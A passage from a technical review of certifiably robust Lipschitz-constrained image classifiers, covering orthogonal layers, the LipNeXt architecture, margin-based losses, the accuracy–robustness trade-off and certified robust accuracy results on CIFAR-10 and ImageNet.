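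The other solution is to work in the frequency domain. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, and a convolution acts on each frequency separately, so a convolution with 64 channels becomes one 64-by-64 complex matrix per frequency. The transform preserves lengths when suitably scaled, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. One can then apply Cayley, LOT or BRO to each matrix.

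A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 frequencies, and each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse even after training. Transforming the constrained matrices back into a kernel doesn't help, because the kernel would usually be as large as the image. The calculation also assumes circular padding, where the image wraps around at its edges.

Many published layers are also less general than ordinary convolutions. *Orthogonium* (2025), which presents a software library of these layers, notes that many recent proposals cover only plain 3-by-3 convolutions and leave out the strided, grouped and dilated ones that are common in modern image networks.

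### Updating the weights without leaving the orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt has no formula that converts θ into W. Its weight matrices start out orthogonal, and the optimiser keeps them so. An ordinary gradient step would break the constraint, much as walking in a straight line from a point on a circle takes one off the circle. The optimiser therefore turns the matrix instead:

W_new = W · exp(−η · S),

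where η is the step size and S is the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG, with G the gradient of the loss. The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is the product of two orthogonal matrices. (The real optimiser also uses running averages of past gradients, as the standard optimiser Adam does.)

Computing a matrix exponential normally takes a lot of computation, but here the exponent is small because it contains the step size. If the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, LipNeXt stops the series after the squared term, and the update then stretches no vector by more than about two parts in ten million. SOC can't use this shortcut because it exponentiates a whole weight matrix rather than a small change to one. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt's method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

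Small errors still accumulate over thousands of updates, so at the end of each epoch (a pass through the training data) LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. To steady training, it also periodically returns to the matrices from several steps earlier and applies only half the total movement since then. Because the layers use only orthogonal matrices and simple operations, Hu and colleagues could train networks with up to two billion parameters in a 16-bit number format. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, so the rounding problems described in the previous section also apply here.

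The optimiser Muon, used with weight decay, can also limit the spectral norm of a weight matrix. At each step, weight decay multiplies the matrix by 1 − ηλ, and Muon then adds an update with spectral norm η. If the matrix's spectral norm is at most 1/λ before the step, it is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ afterwards. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) reports lower Lipschitz bounds and better performance with Muon than with AdamW, a standard optimiser. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves that Muon with weight decay converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum under this limit.

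This version of Muon caps the largest singular value but doesn't stop the others from shrinking. *Muon on the Stiefel Manifold Admits an Exact Closed-Form Update* (2026) gives a formula for updates that keep a matrix's columns orthonormal, which earlier work had not found.

### How LipNeXt does without convolutions

Updates of this kind work on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore has no kernels to learn. To pass information between neighbouring pixels, it moves some of the channels one pixel up, some down, some left and some right, and leaves the rest in place. Moving values around doesn't change the length of a vector, so the shift is exactly 1-Lipschitz. A whole block computes

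Z = σ(M · Rᵀ · shift(R · (X + p)) + b).

R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, σ is the activation, and b is the bias vector. The learned term p differs at each position and so encodes where a pixel is in the image. Because of R, different blocks shift different combinations of channels. Without the shift, Rᵀ and R would cancel, and no information would pass between pixels.

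In the default version, a quarter of the channels move, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 85.0%. Accuracy falls to 62.2% when no channels move. It also falls, to 79.0%, when every channel moves, perhaps because the network loses information about the original positions.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about convolutions on a single channel with circular padding. Such a convolution preserves all distances if and only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. A convolution that preserves distances can therefore only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign.

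If a kernel is no more than half as wide as the image and has several non-zero entries, its convolution can't be orthogonal. We can shift a copy of the kernel until only the last non-zero entry of one overlaps the first of the other. These are two columns of the convolution's matrix, and their dot product isn't zero, so the matrix isn't orthogonal. Hu and colleagues state the theorem for kernels of any size, but it can fail for wider ones. On a ring of three pixels, convolution with the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances, because the wrap-around adds overlaps that cancel.

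The theorem doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, which can be orthogonal without being shifts. LipNeXt uses such convolutions: it multiplies by a matrix R, shifts, and multiplies by Rᵀ, which together make a convolution with non-zero entries at five positions. This convolution is orthogonal whenever R is, so only R has to be kept orthogonal.

### Why a limit on the spectral norm is not enough

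A network with orthogonal weights can still lose most of its slope in the activations. ReLU has zero slope wherever it outputs zero, and 1-Lipschitz layers can't amplify the remaining slope to compensate.

The absolute value |x|, for example, has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which is √2 times as long, so its spectral norm is √2. The last layer adds the two ReLU outputs and also has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing each layer by √2 to bring its norm down to 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope.

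Anil and colleagues proved a general version of this for networks whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1 and whose activations are 1-Lipschitz, never decrease and act on each neuron separately. If the output of such a network has slope 1 almost everywhere (full slope), the network is linear. A network can represent a non-linear function with full slope only if every layer has gradient norm preservation, meaning that gradients keep their length when passed back through it. They also proved that, in a network with full slope, one can replace every weight matrix with one whose singular values are all 1 without changing the function. This is the main theoretical reason for preferring orthogonal matrices to ones whose spectral norm is only capped at 1.

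The GroupSort activation divides a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so gradients keep their length as they pass back through it. With groups of two, GroupSort replaces each pair with its maximum and minimum, and is called MaxMin or MinMax. This version can compute |x| exactly with two weight matrices of spectral norm 1. The first maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), the activation puts the larger value first, and the second, (1/√2, −1/√2), maps the sorted pair to |x|.

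LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the rest unchanged. Taking the absolute value of half the channels is equivalent to MinMax with an orthogonal matrix applied before and after.

Anil and colleagues measured how much the activation matters by training 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of points. This distance is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the two sets, so a more expressive network gets a higher estimate. In one test with 512 inputs, the true distance was 1, and seven-layer networks estimated it as 0.49 with ReLU, 0.88 with MaxMin and 1.00 with an activation that sorts each whole layer.

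The estimate for real and generated images of digits was 0.95 with ReLU and spectral normalisation. Switching only to Björck weights, which are orthogonal, raised it to 1.40, and switching only to MaxMin, an activation that preserves gradients, raised it to 1.36. The networks needed both changes to reach 2.16.

### Which functions can these networks approximate?

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses the fact that a set of 1-Lipschitz functions can do this if it meets two conditions. It must contain the maximum and minimum of any two of its members, and it must be able to match any two values that a 1-Lipschitz function could take at any two points. GroupSort networks meet the first condition because GroupSort can compute maxima and minima.

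But the theorem covers networks that, after the first layer, limit the sum of absolute values in each row of a weight matrix, while networks trained for L2 robustness usually limit the spectral norm. The proof stacks two networks side by side to take their maximum, and stacking can increase the spectral norm. For example, sending x to (x, x) stretches L2 distances by √2 but leaves L-infinity distances unchanged. Anil and colleagues left the spectral-norm case open.

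Such theorems also don't guarantee that the networks will be a practical size. In *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) calculated that for functions with q inputs and bounded slope but no further smoothness, about ε^(−q) parameters are enough to reach an error of ε. By this count, halving the error takes four times as many parameters with two inputs, and 2³⁰⁷² times as many with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Smoother functions need fewer, but a worst-case guarantee of this kind is not very informative about images.

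ReLU is less of an obstacle in residual networks. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that residual ReLU networks with layers like CPL can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply to CPL because CPL doesn't act on each neuron separately. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, it computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which is −|x|. With two inputs and θ = (−1/√2, 1/√2), it computes the maximum and minimum of the pair, so CPL includes MinMax as a special case.

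This theorem doesn't quite cover the networks in use either, because it leaves the first linear layer unconstrained and keeps only the networks that are 1-Lipschitz, whereas practical versions limit the first layer's norm. Murari and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem for networks with explicit limits on every layer and only three more neurons per layer than there are inputs. For several outputs, they could show only that similar networks approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, and the networks themselves aren't guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz.

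Classifiers have several outputs, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues still described that case as unknown. A month later, *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks* (Goujon, 2026) settled it for the L2 distance by proving that plain ReLU networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norms of at most 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, with any number of outputs. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. GroupSort networks can compute anything ReLU networks can, because sorting the pair (t, 0) gives ReLU(t) as the larger value, so the result also settles the question that Anil and colleagues left open.

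This is consistent with the result that ReLU networks can't represent |x| exactly, because they can get as close to it as one likes by using more layers. Goujon's construction places each input in a larger space and turns it gradually towards the desired output. With J equal turns, each turn multiplies all distances by cos(90°/J). A single turn would shrink every distance to zero, but ten turns leave distances at 88% of their original size, and a hundred leave them at 98.8%.

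Each turn is a long sequence of ReLU layers that rotate the space, clip one coordinate and rotate back. Large biases keep the other ReLUs active, so their slope stays at 1. The theorem doesn't limit the depth or width of these networks, and Goujon notes that it doesn't cover how well they train. So ReLU's poor results in experiments are still a good reason to use MinMax.

In networks built for L-infinity robustness, the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix must sum to at most 1. ReLU networks under this limit can't approximate |x| at any depth. González-Sanz and colleagues note that MinMax solves this by sorting (x, −x) and keeping the larger value. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues explained the limitation through Boolean functions, such as a majority vote over 101 bits. A weighted sum can give each bit a weight of at most 1/101 on average, so changing every bit by about 0.005 can overturn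 a close vote. Sorting the bits and taking the middle one is also 1-Lipschitz in L-infinity, but it tolerates changes of up to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues proved that sorting can overcome this kind of weakness but ordinary activations between norm-limited layers can't. The L-infinity-distance neuron also avoids it by replacing the weighted sum with ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest coordinate difference between the input and a stored vector w, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality it is 1-Lipschitz for any w, so its weights need no constraint.

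## How are large margins trained, and must they cost accuracy?

How large a Lipschitz-constrained network's certified radii become depends mainly on the loss, as limiting the network's slope doesn't by itself make its margins large. If we multiply every score of a 1-Lipschitz network by 0.01, the network is still 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, but every certified radius is a hundred times smaller.

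Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y.

An unconstrained network can reduce this loss just by scaling up its scores. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that driving the loss to zero makes such a network's Lipschitz constant grow without limit. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

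A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale up its scores, so they stay close together, and cross-entropy falls only slightly when an image gains a certificate. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, which requires a margin of √2 × 0.141 = 0.2. Suppose the true class leads each of the nine others by exactly 0.2 on every image. The network then classifies every image correctly and certifies it at exactly the target radius, but its loss is 2.12, compared with 2.30 for random guessing.

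The loss also pushes down the wrong classes' scores almost equally, because the push on each score is proportional to that class's probability, and a score 0.2 higher makes a class only 1.22 times as probable. But of these scores, only the highest affects the certificate, so a network can end up with certificates that are, as Brau and colleagues put it, correct but close to zero.

### Losses with a target radius

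The simplest remedy is the hinge loss. For a target radius ε, a Lipschitz constant L and a margin M, it is

max(0, √2 · L · ε − M).

The loss is zero once the margin is large enough for the target radius. Below that, each extra unit of margin reduces the loss by one unit.

Lipschitz-margin training, by Tsuzuku and colleagues, adds √2 · L · ε to the score of every wrong class before computing the cross-entropy. The loss is therefore low only when the true class's original score exceeds every other score by more than this amount. Brau and colleagues describe the method as a smooth version of the hinge loss.

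Prach and Lampert later added a temperature T, which divides the scores before the softmax:

loss = −T · log p_y, with p = softmax((f − m · e_y) / T).

Here f is the vector of scores, and e_y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so the offset m lowers only the true class's score. This has the same effect as raising all the others by m. A typical offset is √2 · L · ε. As T approaches zero, the loss approaches the hinge loss.

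To see what the temperature does, suppose a 1-Lipschitz network has three classes and a target radius of 0.5. Certifying that radius requires a margin of √2 × 0.5 = 0.707. Two images of cats both score 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". The first scores 1.0 for "cat", so its margin is 0.5 and its certified radius is 0.354, below the target. The second scores 1.5 for "cat", so its margin is 1 and its certified radius is 0.707, above the target.

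Subtracting the offset of 0.707 reduces the cat scores to 0.293 and 0.793. The first cat now loses to "dog", and the second still wins. The gradient on the cat score has size 1 − p_cat:

| Temperature | Image below the target radius | Image already certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.003 |

At a temperature of 1, the certified image contributes almost as much to the weight update as the other one, but at 0.05 it contributes almost nothing. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified robust accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy, which makes sense if easy images still influence the weights at the expense of hard ones. For CIFAR-10, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) sets both the offset and the temperature to ¼. This offset corresponds to a radius of 0.177, slightly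 more than the usual target.

### Several competing classes at once

GloRo, whose certifier had the programming faults described earlier, adds an "abstain" class to the network's output. If j is the predicted class, the abstain class has the score

f_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (f_i + ε · K_ji),

where K_ji is an upper bound on how fast the difference between scores j and i can change. Training then applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the scores, including this one. If the predicted class beats "abstain", its prediction is certified at radius ε. In the cat example, with K_ji = √2, the abstain score is 0.5 + 0.707 = 1.207 for both images. This beats the first cat's score of 1.0 but not the second's 1.5. GloRo doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant of each layer in advance. Smaller constants lower the abstain score, so training keeps them down.

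The abstain score depends only on the closest competing class, and lowering that class's score can make another class the closest. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) found that during the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest competitor changed between epochs for more than 30% of images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it changed for only about 10%.

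Their alternative, EMMA (efficient margin maximisation), gives every wrong class its own offset:

loss = −log [ exp(f_y) / Σ_i exp(f_i + ε_i · K_yi) ].

For each wrong class, ε_i is the radius already certified against that class, (f_y − f_i)/K_yi, clipped to [0, ε]. The true class gets no offset. If the certified radius is positive but below the target, the offset raises f_i exactly to f_y. For the first cat, "dog" rises from 0.5 to 1.0 and ties with "cat", while "truck" gets the full offset and rises only to 0.707. Training therefore pushes equally on every competitor that trails the true class by too little, even if it isn't the closest.

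Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, reward the radius directly. For correctly classified images, they add a penalty to the loss that falls as the following quantity rises:

−(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−t · (f_y − f_i)/K_yi).

This smoothly approximates the smallest of the radii certified against each wrong class. With C classes, it underestimates that radius by at most log(C − 1)/t, so a larger t makes it more accurate. Like EMMA, it depends on all the scores.

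### Less effort on easy images

One earlier method, certificate regularisation, subtracts γ · max(M, 0) from cross-entropy. The constant γ sets the strength of this reward, which keeps growing with the margin however large the margin already is. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that the term's gradient jumps where the margin is zero and can dominate the rest of the loss. For their network, BRONet, they use

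loss = −T · (1 − p_y)^β · log p_y,

with p_y calculated using an offset and a temperature as before. The extra factor (1 − p_y)^β shrinks as the margin grows. With T = 0.25 and β = 2, it is 0.52 for the first cat and 0.07 for the second.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The radii varied more with certificate regularisation (variance 0.100) than with logit annealing (0.080). So cross-entropy doesn't always leave the radii near zero, and here logit annealing increased the median by about 10% over cross-entropy.

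Lai and colleagues justify their loss function by arguing that a Lipschitz constraint leaves a network too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint reduces capacity that much.

### The constraint doesn't restrict the decision boundary

Béthune and colleagues observe that if an ordinary network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, and therefore the same accuracy and true robustness. This does not guarantee useful certificates, however, because a network with a very large L has very small margins after the division.

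They also prove a stronger result for two classes: under a mild technical condition, any decision boundary is the zero set of some 1-Lipschitz function whose slope is 1 almost everywhere. An example is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The constraint therefore limits how steeply the score changes without restricting the boundary's shape. Goujon's theorem from the previous section implies that networks with limited spectral norms can approximate such functions.

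In one experiment, a 1-Lipschitz network learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. In another, such a network memorised random labels on CIFAR-100, reaching 99.96% training accuracy.

Béthune and colleagues blame poor accuracy in earlier work partly on the loss. They multiply the scores by a number τ, equal to 1/T, which standard software sets to 1. With τ or the hinge margin tuned, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Across these settings, networks with higher clean accuracy had lower robust accuracy.

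When τ is very small, minimising cross-entropy mostly maximises the average margin. With labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a single score f, the loss behaves like −y · f. This can reduce accuracy. Suppose 60% of class A is at position 0 on a line and 40% at position 2, while 40% of class B is at position 1 and 60% at position 3. A 1-Lipschitz score that zigzags between 0.5 and −0.5 classifies every point correctly with a radius of 0.5. A linear score with slope −1 has a higher average y · f, 0.7 instead of 0.5, but it has only one boundary, so it misclassifies at least a fifth of the data. Béthune and colleagues prove that the error can come arbitrarily close to one half even when the classes don't overlap.

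The HKR loss lets the developer choose between the two aims:

−y · f + α · max(0, m − y · f).

With α = 0, only the average counts. As α grows, the loss behaves more and more like the hinge loss.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

The zigzag in this example works because opposite classes are at least 1 apart. Perfect accuracy at radius ε requires classes to be at least 2ε apart, because no classifier can be correct throughout two overlapping balls with different labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between classes in standard datasets, using L-infinity. In CIFAR-10, training images of different classes were at least 0.212 apart, and test images were at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. A typical attack moves each pixel by at most 0.031. Handwritten digits of different classes were at least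 0.737 apart, and the typical attack size for them is 0.1. Two other datasets were also well separated, except for a few duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then prove that separation is enough. If the classes are at least 2r apart, give each class i the score

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the lowest score. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the image by r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can take the lead. The classifier is therefore perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r.

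The L-infinity measurements don't quite establish that the classes are far enough apart for L2 certificates. A radius of 0.141 requires classes to be 0.282 apart in L2, and an L-infinity distance of 0.212 guarantees an L2 distance of only 0.212. The actual L2 distances are almost certainly much larger, because two different photographs differ at many pixels. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible images, while they measured only those in the datasets.

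Mangal and colleagues extend the argument to certification. They cite Leino's 2023 result that, for separated classes, there is a function whose margin divided by its Lipschitz constant equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. A simple Lipschitz check would then certify every robust prediction. They conclude that accuracy, robustness and certifiability don't conflict in principle.

The best-known counterexample comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019). In their artificial data, one strong feature matches the label most of the time, and many weak features are each only slightly related to it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Their average gives the right class 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the other class reduces that to 0.1%. If the strong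 feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier that uses only that feature is robust to this attack, but its accuracy is 95% rather than 99.9%.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this example overlap and that the theorem needs an attack at least as large as the distance between the class means. Mangal and colleagues add that nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels in such data, while robustness only makes sense if small changes don't change the correct label. This is a good answer for curated benchmarks but a weaker one for ambiguous images. Mangal and colleagues accept that a trade-off is unavoidable when classes aren't separated.

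### A robust classifier can exist without being learnable

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof measures distances to every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Mangal and colleagues concede that an ideal function isn't easy to learn just because it exists, and Prach and Lampert prove that learning it can be practically impossible.

With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, their construction uses inputs of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last number is tiny and has the same sign as the label. An ordinary classifier can always get the label right from the sign of the last number. But an attacker can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the function of the other 22.

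Twenty-two signs have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, no algorithm can do better than chance on average over all possible functions, so average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. This holds even though opposite classes are at least 2 apart and a perfect robust classifier exists, so separation alone doesn't imply that robust learning is feasible.

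Labels of real photographs aren't arbitrary functions, so Prach and Lampert looked for the same pattern in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 strongest left about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. Small changes to an image can erase such weak signals. The 16 strongest components contain 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only about 43% test accuracy. Ordinary training on these 16 and the weak components together reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

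These results point to a lack of data more than a lack of capacity. Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs with an offset of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. One network certified almost every CIFAR-10 training image at that radius, but did much worse on test images. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in an adversarially trained network without a Lipschitz constraint. Its accuracy under attack was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

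These networks can still underfit. Béthune and colleagues found that with a small τ, training and validation accuracy stayed close but levelled off early. In Prach and Lampert's experiment with 16 components, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified robust accuracy on the training images, but only 64% when random crops and other alterations added variety to the training data. Prach and Lampert expect much larger datasets to require larger networks, so Lai and colleagues' concern about capacity may matter more as datasets grow.

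Prach and Lampert built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. The constraint therefore didn't prevent high accuracy, but they couldn't get robust predictions to generalise as well from the same data.

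## How much robustness has been certified?

The highest certified robust accuracy (CRA) that a Lipschitz network has reached on CIFAR-10 is 81.7%, at the usual L2 radius of 36/255 (0.141). LipNeXt, which shifts channels instead of using convolutions, achieved this with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes rather than ten, its CRA at the same radius is 41.2%. Both results date from 2026, and no Lipschitz network seems to have beaten them since.

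The table compares them with earlier networks, using scores compiled by Lai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Cayley, LOT and AOL are named after the layers they use. LiResNet is a residual convolutional network from 2023 that its developers later enlarged. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of block reflectors. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Test set and L2 radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Clean accuracy | CRA |
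|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| | LOT (2022) | 18 million | no | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| | AOL (2022) | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| | LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
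| | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet (2023 version) | 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

For networks trained without generated images, certified robust accuracy (CRA) on CIFAR-10 rose by about 12 points between 2021 and 2026. The ranking of methods depends on the radius. At 108/255, three times the usual radius, AOL certifies 49.0% of test images, compared with 43.3% for the LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. In exchange, AOL has low clean accuracy. With generated images, the larger LipNeXt reaches 55.8% at that radius.

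Some of the older scores may be too high, because some layers may have exceeded their Lipschitz limit. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) describes a fault in the public code for SLL, one of the residual layers, that let the layer's Lipschitz constant exceed 1. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's iterative method can converge to a matrix that isn't orthogonal. With a common random initialisation, the matrix still wasn't orthogonal after 50 iterations.

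### Why there are two LipNeXt scores on ImageNet

The two LipNeXt rows for ImageNet describe separately trained networks. Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, which gives a training radius of 0.21 for the first network and 1.5 for the second. Their loss, EMMA, caps its offsets at the training radius, so training for 0.21 does little to widen margins beyond what that radius needs. A radius of 1.5 needs margins about seven times as large.

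Training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points, from 57.0% to 41.0%. At their respective test radii, the network trained for the smaller radius certifies 72% of the images it classifies correctly, and the other certifies 55%. The ​scores at the two radii come from different networks, so nobody has shown one network with both 57.0% clean accuracy and a CRA of 22.4% at radius 1. But the CIFAR-10 scores at different radii come from the same network.

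### Gains from larger networks

Hu and colleagues measured how network size affects CRA on 400 ImageNet classes, at a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, widening the network from 64 million to a billion parameters raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less. Increasing it from 8 to 32 blocks added 3.8 points, but increasing it to 128 added only 0.6 more.

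On all 1,000 classes, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 36/255. These gains are small for twice the size, but LipNeXt is quick to train. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the billion-parameter network took 8.9 minutes per epoch, compared with 10.5 for BRONet, which has only 86 million parameters. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at a precision that such processors handle slowly.

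Earlier designs were harder to enlarge. LiResNet gained little from more than about a dozen convolutional blocks. Hu, Leino and colleagues raised its CRA on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 73.4% by adding eight wide, fully connected layers near the end. Using sixteen such layers raised it to only 73.7%. Making the fully connected layers orthogonal added another 2.2 points to the version with eight.

### Gains from generated images

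Training on generated images has raised CRA more than most changes of architecture. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its CRA on CIFAR-10 was 69.2% with real images alone and 78.1% with three generated images for every real one. Generated images alone gave 75.4%, more than real images alone, presumably because there were many more of them.

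These images depend partly on data from outside CIFAR-10. The diffusion model learned from the CIFAR-10 training set, but a classifier pre-trained on 940 million other photographs then removed the fifth of the images that fitted their labels worst. This filter added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 with the better of two generators. It added 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, probably because generators more often produce an image of the wrong class when there are a hundred classes.

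On ImageNet, adding two million generated images to the training data raised BRONet's CRA from 37.6% to 40.7%. That is half a point below the LipNeXt network with two billion parameters, which is 23 times as large but was trained without generated images. LipNeXt's lead at this radius is much larger when BRONet is trained on real images alone. In clean accuracy, LipNeXt leads even the better of the two BRONets by 4.7 points.

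Larger networks need the generated images because of robust overfitting, in which a network fits its training images better but becomes less robust on new ones. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CRA on CIFAR-10 by 2.0 points at 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging it further raised clean accuracy but lowered CRA. With generated images, the next doubling in size raised CRA from 79.2% to 81.7%.

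Hu, Leino and colleagues instead argue that generated images help because they are easier on average. In their view, Lipschitz networks have too little capacity and waste much of it on unusually hard images. This may be true of LiResNet, which was hard to enlarge, but it doesn't explain why a larger LipNeXt does worse until it gets more data.

### Can more data close the gap?

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, doubling the number of epochs each time they halved the number of images so that total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy (CRA). Extra computation on the same images helped much less than extra images. Convolutional and fully connected networks did about equally well after long training.

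Taken at face value, this trend is encouraging. The networks reached about 62% with the full 50,000 images. If each doubling of the training set added 5 points, they would reach 95% after between six and seven doublings, or with about 5 million images.

But the trend can't continue unchanged, because CRA can't exceed 100%. Prach and Lampert found that CRA follows an S-shaped curve, with a straight middle section when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images. On MNIST, where scores are already high, the curve had flattened.

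BRONet's results are a rough check on the figure of 5 points per doubling of training data. Four million generated images enlarged its CIFAR-10 training set about 80-fold, or a little over six doublings. At that rate, they should have added more than 30 points, but Lai and colleagues gained 7.7, about 1.2 per doubling. The check is harsh because generated images are probably less useful for training than new photographs, and BRONet stayed the same size. Prach and Lampert also found that the gains from generated images fade if the network doesn't grow.

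At 1.2 points per doubling of the data, raising LipNeXt's CRA from 81.7% to 95% would take about eleven more doublings, or some 8 billion images. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that data alone won't close the gap, even at a radius of 0.141. Progress probably also requires larger networks and better use of each image.

Prach and Lampert offer a possible reason for the slow, logarithmic growth. If a prediction depends mostly on the few training images nearest to the test image, each new image is less likely than the last to be among them. Consistent with this, the distance to the nearest training image shrinks roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of images. They estimate that the training set would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical CIFAR-10 test image to have a neighbour at a distance of about 1.

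### Comparison with randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks are still the leading methods for L2 certificates, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing is more accurate, especially when a diffusion model removes the added noise before classification.

On ImageNet at radius 1, LipNeXt's 22.4% is 8 points higher than the earlier Lipschitz network's result in the table, but well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues certified with smoothing in 2019, with a clean accuracy of 57%. They tested only 500 images, so the 37% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, much less than the gap between their result and LipNeXt's. Smoothing has since improved, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) presents a faster method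 that beats earlier ones on ImageNet, except those that use diffusion models.

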